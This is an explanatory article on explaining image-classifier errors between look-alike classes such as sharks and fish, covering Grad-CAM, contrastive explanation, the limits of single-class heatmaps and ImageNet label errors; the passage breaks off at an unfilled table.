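# Explaining image classifier errors by comparing confusable classes, such as sharks and fish

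## How a classifier scores an image, and what an explanation of the score explains

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set by training on labelled examples. Because nobody writes the rules by hand, people can't find out why a picture got its label by reading the program. Explainable AI tries to supply the reasons afterwards. These explanations are most clearly needed when the label is wrong, and many wrong labels involve classes that look alike, such as two species of seabird, a convertible and a coupé, or a shark and a fish. Explaining such an error means explaining why one of two similar classes scored higher than the other.

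Shark and fish are the running example. Biologists classify sharks as fish, but here the label "fish" covers only fish other than sharks, so labeling a shark "fish" counts as an error.

### From pixels to a label

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives a classifier more than 150,000 numbers as input (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022, *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*). Researchers designed many of the standard explanation methods for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across these numbers. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid whose values are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs in the picture. Later layers apply new filters to the earlier maps, so the patterns grow from edges and textures towards parts of objects. The maps also get coarser, and in the last convolutional layer of VGG, a much-studied older network, each is only 14 by 14.

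In the simplest design the rest takes two steps. The network averages each feature map over all its positions, which leaves one number per map, or per channel, as engineers call it. Then a final linear layer multiplies each of these pooled numbers by a weight and adds up the products, with a separate set of weights for every class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM*, write the result for class *c* as

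$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A_{ij}^k$$

where $A_{ij}^k$ is the value of feature map *k* at row *i* and column *j*, *Z* is the number of positions in the map, and $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects channel *k* to class *c*. The total $y^c$ is the logit of the class, its raw score. (Real networks usually add a constant per class as well.)

A toy network with four channels and three classes illustrates the arithmetic. The numbers are invented, and real channels seldom have such clear meanings. The input image shows a shark whose skin looks scaly because of the way it reflects the light.

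| Channel responds to | Pooled value | Weight for fish | Weight for shark | Weight for dolphin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Blue water | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Scales | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Gill slits | 0.5 | −0.6 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| **Logit** | | **4.1** | **3.6** | **1.2** |

Logits can be any size and can be negative, so they are hard to interpret. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

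$$p^c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_s e^{y^s}}$$

In this example, the probabilities are 60% for fish, 37% for shark and 3% for dolphin. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit, so it mislabels the shark as a fish.

All three class scores used the same four pooled values. Wang and Wang stress in *Why Not Other Classes?* that the classes in deep classifiers generally share every feature and learned parameter up to the final layer, where a single linear step separates them. Transformers, a newer type of network, build their features differently but usually end with the same kind of layer.

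One picture shows one error. To see whether it belongs to a pattern, an analyst runs the classifier over a set of pictures with known labels and tabulates the outcomes in a confusion matrix, with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. With 100 invented test pictures of each animal it might look like this:

| True class | Predicted shark | Predicted fish | Predicted dolphin |
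|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 70 | 26 | 4 |
| Fish | 9 | 88 | 3 |
| Dolphin | 5 | 3 | 92 |

The diagonal holds the correct answers, 250 out of 300. Each cell off the diagonal counts one kind of error, and some kinds are much more common than others. This classifier labels sharks as fish almost three times as often as it labels fish as sharks, which can't be seen from the overall accuracy of 83%. The matrix contains only counts, so it doesn't show what in those 26 pictures made the wrong class score higher.

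### Attribution maps and the choice of target

The usual tool for this is an attribution map. Abhishek and Kamath define attribution as assigning each input feature (each pixel, for an image) its contribution to one chosen output unit of the network. The contributions form a heatmap when laid over the image. Some methods find them by hiding patches of the image and recording how the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a given number inside the network rose very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all its numbers.

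Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, belongs to the gradient family and is the basis for several of the comparative methods that came later. It works on the last convolutional layer, on the reasoning that the maps there are the best compromise between meaningful patterns and knowledge of where in the picture they occur. For a chosen class *c* it first computes a weight for each channel by averaging the gradient of the class's score over all positions of that channel's map:

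$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\,\partial y^c / \partial A_{ij}^k}{Z}$$

A large positive $\alpha_k^c$ means that more of pattern *k* would raise the score of class *c*. The method then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and passes the sum through a function called ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

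The result has the same resolution as the feature maps, 14 by 14 in VGG, and software enlarges it to the size of the image for display.

In the toy network, the pooled values feed straight into the linear layer, so the channel weights $\alpha_k^c$ are the weights in the table, apart from a constant factor that brightens or dims the whole map without changing its pattern. Suppose that at a position behind the shark's head, the gill-slit map has a value of 3, the scales map has a value of 0.5 and the other two are zero. For the class "fish", the weighted sum there is 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.2, which ReLU sets to zero, so the gills stay dark. For the class "shark", the sum at the same position is −0.4 × 0.5 + 1.6 × 3 = 4.6, probably one of the brightest spots on the map. In a deeper network with more layers after the feature maps, the method is the same, but the gradients only approximate what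 those layers do (Selvaraju and colleagues call the weights a partial linearization).

Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to keep only the features that count in favour of the chosen class. They reasoned that negative values probably belong to other categories in the picture, and without the ReLU their maps sometimes highlighted more than the object they were trying to locate. The ReLU is sensible for locating objects, but it makes the maps less useful for studying an error because it discards whatever counted against the winning class.

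The user chooses the class *c* in the two formulas by starting the backward pass with a 1 for that class and a 0 for every other class. The output at which the backward pass starts is the target output, the quantity that the map divides among the parts of the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the target can be any differentiable output, not only a class score, and they applied the method to words in a caption and to answers in a question-answering system. In one example, they kept the network, a picture of a fire hydrant and a question about its colour the same, and changed only the target answer. The map for "red" covered the red lower part, the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

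So the target is a free choice, though people rarely treat it as one. Abhishek and Kamath describe the standard routine for gradient methods as a forward pass to get the predicted label, then a backward pass from that label. For a shark mislabelled as a fish, this produces a map of the evidence for "fish". Such a map has well-known limits as an explanation of the error.

Anyone explaining a classifier's score must also choose whether to explain the logit of a class or its probability. Suppose the toy picture had contained twice as much fin. The fish logit would have risen from 4.1 to 6.1, but the fish probability would have risen only from 60% to 61%, because the shark logit would also have risen by 2 points. Fins would therefore get much of the credit in an explanation of the logit but very little in an explanation of the probability. Wang and Wang argue that researchers routinely fail to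 distinguish the two. Most methods that work backwards through the network explain a logit, they write, while most methods that perturb the picture explain a probability. Classifiers written in PyTorch, a common programming library, usually leave out the softmax step, so a method designed for probabilities often explains logits without anyone intending it to. Anyone judging an attribution map should therefore first find out whether it explains a logit or a probability.

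### "Why this rather than that?"

A map of the fish score explains why the classifier gave the image that score. Someone looking at a mislabelled shark usually has the narrower question of why the classifier chose fish rather than shark.

Philosophers of science have worked on the difference since at least the early 1980s. Gijsbers (2017), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, retells one of their favourite examples, in which a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks. Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed banks rather than leading an honest life, which was what the priest wanted to know. Peter Lipton, whose 1990 paper on the subject is the one AI researchers usually cite, called the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. For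 a classifier, the fact is the predicted class and the foil is the comparison class.

The idea reached AI research largely through *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Its first main finding is that people explain by contrast. They ask why one event happened instead of another, often without stating the other. In one example, Elizabeth opened a door because she was hot. Being hot explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because it is a reason for both. Likewise, fins don't explain why an image is classified as "fish" rather than "shark", because both animals have them.

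Under Lipton's Difference Condition, a good answer must cite a cause of the fact together with "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q", where Q is the foil (quoted in *Contrastive Explanation*, 2018). Lipton developed the condition partly in response to the philosopher David Lewis, who thought it was enough to cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lewis gave the example of his own visit to Monash University in 1979. He went to Monash rather than Oxford because Monash invited him. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton objected that if Oxford had invited Lewis too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Under Lipton's condition, the invitation explains this only if Oxford did not also invite him.

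In the toy picture, Lipton's condition rules out fins and blue water as an answer to "why fish, rather than shark?", because they raised both scores equally. The scale-like glint raised the fish score and lowered the shark score, so "because the skin looked scaly" is a candidate answer. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a real network and a picture of a spoonbill. For the question "why spoonbill?", Grad-CAM highlighted the shape and colour of the bird's body. For "why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", the paper's contrastive method highlighted the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in a flamingo.

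Lipton's theory does not fit classifiers perfectly, for a reason he gave himself. He wrote that his model works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare, such as one patient who fell ill and another who did not. It struggles to explain why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, because there is only one thermometer and it did only one thing. A single picture with a single label looks much like the thermometer. An analyst can avoid the problem by asking why one shark was classified as a fish when another was classified as a shark. *Contrastive Explanation* calls such questions bi-factual, and Lipton's condition suits them well. Alternatively, the analyst can stay with one picture and use the fact that the network computed both scores. The shark score was lower, but it can still be traced channel by channel and compared with the fish score. Most contrastive heatmaps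 depend on this second approach, which stretches Lipton's idea somewhat.

Lipton also left open how to handle several differences that favour opposite outcomes, which is the normal situation in a classifier. Even in the toy example, the scales favoured fish while the gill slits favoured shark, and weighing one against the other requires arithmetic on the gap between the two logits.

Philosophers still disagree about whether *all* explanation is contrastive. Miller reports with approval the view that it is, and Wang and Wang rely on this view when they write that people who ask about a classification implicitly want to know why the image wasn't assigned to another class. The philosophers they cite for this made weaker claims. By Gijsbers's account, Lipton was agnostic about whether non-contrastive explanation exists, and Eric Barnes, writing in 1994, claimed only that explanations that look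 non-contrastive are often contrastive. Others hold that some questions, particularly those people ask out of curiosity, have no foil. Gijsbers considers contrastive explanations fragments of a fuller explanation that nobody ever gives completely. Error analysis doesn't require settling this disagreement, because a confusion between two classes already supplies the foil.

Gijsbers's picture of fragments carries the practical warning that an answer to "why fish rather than shark?" covers only that pair of classes. Lipton gives an example from everyday life. One evening he went to see the play *Jumpers* when *Candide* was also on. His taste for contemporary plays explained why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out that night. If dolphin replaces shark in the question about the image, the fins become part of the answer, though they had no part in the first one, because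 the toy network gives them a weight of 1.0 for fish and only 0.6 for dolphin.

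## What a heatmap for one class cannot say about an error

The standard map for the mislabelled shark explains only the fish score, but the error depends on the shark score too. The classifier chose fish because the fish score was 4.1 and the shark score was 3.6. It would have chosen shark if the shark score had been 4.5. Wang and Wang build on this with a short algebraic argument that a single-class map can change drastically while the classifier's decisions stay the same.

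### Different maps from classifiers that always agree

The argument concerns the last linear layer, where a feature's attribution is usually its value multiplied by its weight for the chosen class. In the toy network with only the classes fish and shark, adding 2 to the gill-slit channel's weight for each class leaves the channel's pooled value at 0.5.

| | Fish, before | Shark, before | Fish, after | Shark, after |
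|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for gill slits | −0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Gill slits' share of the logit | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Share of the other three channels | 4.4 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| **Logit** | **4.1** | **3.6** | **5.1** | **4.6** |
| **Probability** | **62%** | **38%** | **62%** | **38%** |

Both logits rise by 1.0, so the gap between them stays at 0.5 and the probabilities don't change. This holds for every picture, because the change adds twice that picture's gill-slit value to both scores. The two networks therefore give the same probabilities for every image, even though gill slits count against fish in the first network and in favour of fish in the second.

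The new weights change the heatmaps. At the position behind the shark's head, Grad-CAM's weighted sum for fish was −1.2, which ReLU set to zero. It is now 1.2 × 0.5 + 1.4 × 3 = 4.8. An analyst looking at the second network's map for "fish" would see bright gills and might well conclude that the network had learned to treat gill slits as a sign of a fish other than a shark.

The change doesn't affect the difference between the two classes. Gill slits contributed −0.3 − 0.8 = −1.1 to fish's lead over shark before the change, and they contribute 0.7 − 1.8 = −1.1 after it.

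Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that adding the same function of the image, whatever it is, to every logit can change each logit's gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss (the measure of error that training minimises). *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a real network and a picture of a soccer ball. Altering the network changed the Grad-CAM map computed from the logit radically, but the map computed from the probability stayed the same.

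A classifier with two classes can avoid the problem by having a single output, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Wang and Wang prove that, under ordinary training, the weights of this output are equivalent to the difference between the two sets of weights in a two-output network. A heatmap of the single output therefore already compares the two classes, whereas a heatmap of one logit in a classifier with three or more classes and one logit per class does not compare any of them.

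The algebra proves that the network's decisions don't determine the single-class map. However, the logits of ordinary networks may never contain hidden terms, whether added deliberately or produced by training. Srinivas and Fleuret raise a version of this objection by asking why the gradients of ordinary networks look so orderly when they could be anything. Experiments are needed to show how misleading the maps of ordinary networks are.

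Wang and Wang's network misclassified a photograph of a black-footed albatross, giving it a 73% probability of being a northern fulmar, another seabird, and only 22% of being an albatross. Grad-CAM highlighted the bird for both classes. Wang and Wang had left out the ReLU, so the albatross map also had negative values, and they blurred the parts of the picture that counted against albatross according to the map. If the map was right, blurring them should have raised the albatross probability, but that probability fell below 5% and the fulmar's rose to 95%.

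### Maps for the top two classes

The albatross is only one example, but Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured how much the maps for two competing classes differ across many images. For each combination of network and dataset, they drew 1,000 random validation images and kept those that the network classified correctly. They computed one map per image for the highest-scoring class and another for the runner-up, then calculated what share of the brightest 5% of pixels the two maps had in common.

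Williamson and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the median overlap was below 50%. The null hypothesis was that it is 50% or more, so a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the maps depend on the class. The table gives the p-values for Grad-CAM and four of its variants on networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. DenseNet has two columns because they read the maps from two layers.

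| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet, last convolutional layer | DenseNet, final normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

For Grad-CAM the test could not reject high overlap on ConvNeXt, ResNet or VGG. (It could on all of them for CASE, the comparative heatmap method that the paper proposes.)

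Grad-CAM's p-value of 0.87 on ConvNeXt doesn't show whether the typical overlap is above or below 50%, because failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't prove it. The p-values of 1 on ResNet and VGG are more informative. In a one-sided test, a p-value that close to 1 means that the same test run in the opposite direction would have found overlap significantly above 50%.

A rejection is weaker evidence than it looks because the threshold is lenient. Two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by only about 5%, but two maps could overlap by 40% and still count as distinct. The measure is also coarse, because ResNet's last feature maps are only 7 by 7, so 5% of the image is about two and a half cells. The test therefore checks little more than whether the two maps peak in the same place.

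The heatmaps for fish and shark can overlap heavily even when both are accurate, because the evidence for both classes may lie on the animal's body. A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not what kind of evidence it is. On one patch of skin, a scaly glint may raise the fish score while the edge of a gill slit raises the shark score, and both maps will be bright there. This makes the pair of maps nearly useless for explaining the error.

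Williamson and colleagues used only correctly classified images, where the runner-up may be an unrelated class with a tiny probability. In an error between confusable classes, the two leading classes usually look alike, so their heatmaps would probably overlap more. But the researchers didn't measure this overlap.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) provide some evidence on cases where the two leading classes are closer in probability. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, they repeated Wang and Wang's experiments with a VGG network trained on 200 bird species, using randomly chosen images where the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. The single-class maps for the two leading species looked much the same and differed mostly in intensity. When the researchers blurred everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked as favourable to the leading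 species, that species' probability relative to the runner-up rose only from 71% to 75% on average, so the highlighted regions contained little that separated the two species.

### Why DenseNet looked better

Every method initially passed the test on DenseNet. Williamson and colleagues retrained the network five times on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and got the same result each time, so it wasn't an accident of training. But when they took the maps from the final normalisation layer, slightly later in the network, only Score-CAM and CASE still passed. Grad-CAM's p-value rose from below 0.0001 to 1.

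They attribute the difference to the number of active channels. For a typical class, fewer than 20 channels were active in the last convolutional layer, compared with around 1,050 in the normalisation layer and several hundred in the layers they used in the other networks. They take this to mean that the convolutional layer holds a small set of highly class-specific features.

The map from DenseNet's last convolutional layer may look class-specific only because it covers so little of the evidence. Each layer in DenseNet adds a few new channels to a growing stack, and the classifier at the end uses the whole stack. In this version, the last convolutional layer adds only 32 of the final 1,920 channels, so its map leaves out almost everything the classifier uses. The normalisation layer contains the whole stack, and there the maps for the two classes coincide again. That result is more relevant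 to an error analysis because it covers all the evidence the network used to choose between the classes. Anyone who presents a Grad-CAM map should at least name the layer it came from.

### Vision transformers

Williamson and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, typically 196, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Its layers then pass information between all the tokens, so a token late in the network may hold information from outside its own patch. To use Grad-CAM on a transformer, Eriksson and colleagues had to assume that the tokens still correspond to their places in the image.

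The weight-shift argument also applies to transformers. According to *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026), many of them average their tokens and pass the result to a linear layer, as the toy network does with its feature maps. Multiplying each token by the classifier's weights for a class gives that class's heatmap, and adding the same amount to the corresponding weight in every class changes the heatmap without changing any prediction.

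No published test appears to measure how far a transformer's maps for its top two classes overlap. Recent work on transformers mostly examines other questions. *DAVE* (2026), for example, compares methods by how well their maps for the predicted class locate the object and how that class's probability changes as pixels are removed. These tests can't detect whether the runner-up would have had the same map. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published adaptations, also found that papers often fail to report which layer they used or how they combined the tokens, and a few don't make clear which output they took the gradient of. The choice of layer mattered a lot in DenseNet, so these omissions make results from different transformer papers hard to compare.

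### Whether the map depends on the network at all

Williamson and colleagues changed the class but kept the same network. In the earlier *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the network instead. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, working back from the output until they had replaced them all, and compared the maps at each stage with the original. In a second check, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

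Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which produces crisper pictures by discarding negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same maps no matter how many layers were random. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. Its positive and negative values were soon scrambled, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures much like some of these maps. A heatmap that traces the outline of a shark may therefore reflect the photograph more than the classifier.

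*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the results for particular methods, reporting that they depend on the images used. In pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. Passing also doesn't guarantee that a method's maps distinguish between classes. Grad-CAM passed the original checks, but its maps for the top two classes still overlapped on ResNet and VGG. Researchers continue to use the checks on newer designs. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the maps from an interpretable transformer changed with its weights, as they should.

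### Causes that leave no trace on the map

Even a heatmap that faithfully reflects the network may not show why the network made an error. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted known faults in classifiers and checked whether heatmaps revealed them. In one test, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird pasted onto sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it classified pictures of sky or bamboo alone with 97% accuracy. The heatmaps did reveal this fault by highlighting the background.

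Heatmaps didn't reveal mislabelled training data. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels and compared each affected picture's heatmap with the one from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. This is a serious limitation for studying confusable classes, because people confuse them too. If annotators had labelled many small sharks as fish, the classifier would have learned to do the same, and its heatmaps would probably look normal.

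The same researchers asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier and to rate on a five-point scale whether they would recommend it. They saw the pictures, the predicted labels and the heatmaps. They rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but mostly because they could see its predictions were wrong. The classifier that relied on backgrounds got a median rating of 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, and some participants still recommended it even though most said the map didn't highlight what they expected.

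Errors are harder to explain when nobody knows which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays and dog pictures to associate one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. When the researchers knew about the cue and used pictures containing it, the maps highlighted the tag and the stripes, but not the blur. However, the maps also tended to highlight the tag in networks that did not use it, so a highlighted tag could be a false alarm.

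On pictures without the cue, three of the four heatmap methods gave maps that differed noticeably from those of a clean network, with similarities between 0.32 and 0.42. This difference is of little practical use because an analyst rarely has a clean network for comparison. In a study with 200 participants, no type of explanation led people who hadn't been warned about the cue to reject the faulty classifier conclusively. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the conclusion, proposing a different way to measure detection and arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Neither of the two studies by Adebayo and colleagues included Grad-CAM, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

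The 2022 paper recommends testing a suspected cue on pictures that contain it and computing the map for the class associated with that cue. For example, if many training pictures of fish show an angler's hands, the analyst should use a picture of a shark held in someone's hands and compute the map for "fish", since the map for "shark" may show nothing unusual.

### A limit that changing the target does not remove

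*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit. It applies to attribution methods that are both complete and linear, two properties that their designers usually count as strengths. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, are both complete and linear.

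Two models with a single feature show how such a method can fail. The feature is the amount of scaly glint, which is 1 in the picture and 0 in the baseline. In model A, the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the glint increases. In model B, it rises from 0 to 2 at a glint of 0.5, then falls to 1. Both scores end 1 point above the baseline, so a complete method must give the glint an attribution of 1 in both models. But adding a little more glint to the picture would raise the score in A and lower it in B, and the attribution doesn't show this difference.

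Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any example and any feature, provided the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. Someone who has only the attribution and wants to know how the output responds to changes near the example therefore has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing. They also ran experiments on three sets of small images, where even methods the theorem doesn't cover, such as plain gradients, did about as well as guessing. Those experiments tested individual pixels, though, and an error analyst is more likely to ask about a larger feature, such as a fin.

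The theorem holds for any output, including the difference between two logits, so a comparative target fixes the weight-shift problem but not the one the theorem describes. Attributions are still reliable for linear models, so the arithmetic in the toy network's last layer is safe, and gradients are reliable for very small changes. For other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and recording what the model does. For ten pixels under a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a modest effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, assuming the output never changes faster than the input.

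### What single-class maps do well

Single-class maps are still good at locating objects. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), maps for the predicted class fell on the relevant object in three vision transformers. Single-class maps also respond to the choice of class when the classes are separate objects in the picture. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) scores methods by removing patches in order of importance and recording how the output changes. Attention rollout, which traces how a transformer mixes its patches and ignores the class, scored 0.27 on ImageNet but only 0.15 on pictures with two classes of object. A class-specific gradient method rose from 0.37 to 0.43. If a photograph contains a dog and a cat, a map for one class is enough to find the right animal. But when a classifier mistakes a shark for a fish, there is only one animal to find, and locating it does not explain the error.

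Single-class heatmaps have also exposed real faults. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network and an older type of classifier that both recognised horses with excellent accuracy in PASCAL VOC, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The older classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a previously unnoticed tag naming their source. The researchers edited the pictures to confirm the cause. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's horse score, and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

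A heatmap for one class was enough here because the tag appeared distinctively on horse pictures, so it was evidence for "horse" and little else. The tag was also visible in a corner where no part of a horse should be. By contrast, the fins and blue water in the shark picture are evidence for both sharks and fish, and they appear where anyone would expect them.

Even so, the researchers in the same study looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes and missed another fault. The neural network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from the padding they had added at the edges of the pictures to make them square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. They found this only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups of similar ones and the aeroplane maps fell into clearly separate clusters. They then changed the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

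## Sorting the errors and choosing the comparison class

Comparing fish with shark can explain an error only if the picture really shows a shark. Benchmark labels are wrong often enough that an analyst should check this first. The errors that remain after this check have different causes, and the cause affects which second class is worth comparing.

### Checking that the error is one

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every apparent mistake that a large vision transformer made on about 20,000 ImageNet validation images. The model seemed to make 676 mistakes, even though the labels allowed several correct classes per image. Five reviewers examined these and discussed the images they disagreed on. In 298 cases (44%), the prediction was correct or unclear, or the original label was at fault. Some predictions took research to confirm. The reviewers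 accepted that one yellow car was a taxi, for example, only after recognising a bridge in the background and finding photographs of that city's taxis. The result was similar for a second model, where 92 of the 198 predictions that nobody had reviewed before were correct or had a problematic label.

Animal labels are particularly unreliable because the people who labelled ImageNet weren't specialists. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, had 20 experts examine all 13,450 validation images of wild animals and found 12.3% of them mislabelled, ranging from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. In the class for the black-footed ferret, an endangered species, 98% of the pictures were wrong, and nearly all of those showed domestic ferrets. In the class "crane", 22% showed herons and egrets, many of them from a species of egret that has its own ImageNet class. A classifier that recognises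 such an egret is marked wrong, and the confusion matrix records a crane mistaken for an egret. An analyst who then asks why the classifier chose "egret" rather than "crane" may get a sensible-looking heatmap, even though the classifier was right.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough relabelling so far in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Their trained annotators reviewed all 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed more than one ImageNet class and 3.8% showed none.

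Those rates cover all images, but an error analyst looks only at the ones the classifier got wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the new annotations to measure the difference. Labels were wrong for 11.1% of all images, but for 28% of the images that one ResNet-50 misclassified and 61% of those that all 66 classifiers in a test misclassified. A classifier usually agrees with a correct label and disagrees with a wrong one, so mislabeled images make up a larger share of its errors. If the 28% applied to the 26 images labeled shark that the toy classifier called fish, about seven of them wouldn't show sharks.

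In Guo's test, only 11% of the images that every model got wrong were correctly labelled pictures of a single kind of object for which no model named a class that was present. Most of the rest had wrong labels or several labelled objects. Running a few other classifiers is therefore an easy way to find the labels to check first. But the exact percentages depend on who did the relabelling. In an earlier relabelling of ImageNet, the overall rate is 15.7%, and the two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

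Multimodal models, which take both text and images, can do part of the checking. Guo used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as judges on images that classifiers had failed. When both called a label wrong, they were right 86% of the time, but they caught only 68% of the wrong labels. On randomly chosen images, these figures fell to 68% and 47%. Human annotators also make mistakes. Volkov and colleagues report that when GPT-4o disagreed with their trained annotators on a set of difficult images, the annotators adopted its answer about half the time.

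A list of mismatches between prediction and label also leaves out errors that the classifier and the label share. In Volkov and colleagues' tests, correcting the labels raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6%, but it raised the accuracy of EVA-02, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, only from 91.33% to 91.38%. EVA-02 had probably learned ImageNet's labelling patterns, so the corrections took away about as many points as they added. On single-class pictures whose old label was wrong, EVA-02 was right only 36% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-5.4.

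The training labels should be checked as well. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation images with pixel-identical copies in the training set, all labelled differently there. In many cases both labels were defensible because the picture showed two things. If the training images closest to a misclassified shark are labelled "fish", the network probably learned the error from them, which heatmaps rarely reveal.

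### Sorting the errors that remain

Vasudevan and colleagues sorted the 378 real mistakes by hand. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that does roughly the same and applies it to 962 models. The program tries the possible explanations from mildest to most severe and stops at the first that fits, so an error with several causes always gets the mildest.

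The program first removes two kinds of false error. One comes from overlapping classes. ImageNet has a class "tusker", meaning any animal with tusks, so the program accepts "tusker" for a picture labelled "African elephant". It doesn't accept "African elephant" for a picture labelled "tusker", because the animal could be a boar. The other kind comes from missing labels. A picture labelled only "ox" may also show a barn and a fence, so the answer "barn" is counted as an error even though it is correct. Missing labels account for up to 60% of a model's apparent errors.

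The program then checks for confusions between similar classes, known in the literature as fine-grained errors. Peychev and colleagues went through the 1,000 ImageNet classes by hand and formed 161 superclasses, each a set of classes that an untrained person might reasonably confuse. If the predicted class and a correct class share a superclass, the program labels the error fine-grained.

The next type of error involves objects outside the label set. One picture labelled "coral reef" shows two blue-cheeked butterflyfish, which have no ImageNet class, and the classifier predicted "rock beauty", a similar fish. To detect such cases, the program retrieves the ten most similar training images. If any of them belongs to the predicted superclass, the program uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to choose among candidate names from inside and outside ImageNet. The error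 counts as out-of-vocabulary if the best-scoring name is not an ImageNet class.

Untypical examples, such as an oddly shaped whistle that the classifier labelled as perfume, come from a list that the human panel compiled. The last explanation is spurious co-occurrence, where the predicted class is absent but often appears alongside something that is present. For example, a classifier may predict "ski" for a picture that shows a ski mask and mountains but no skis. The program identifies these errors using 1,019 pairs of classes that often appear in the same picture. Any remaining error counts as an unexplained failure.

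For the 378 mistakes, the program's results can be set beside the panel's:

| Category | Panel | Program | Same image, same category |
|---|---|---|---|
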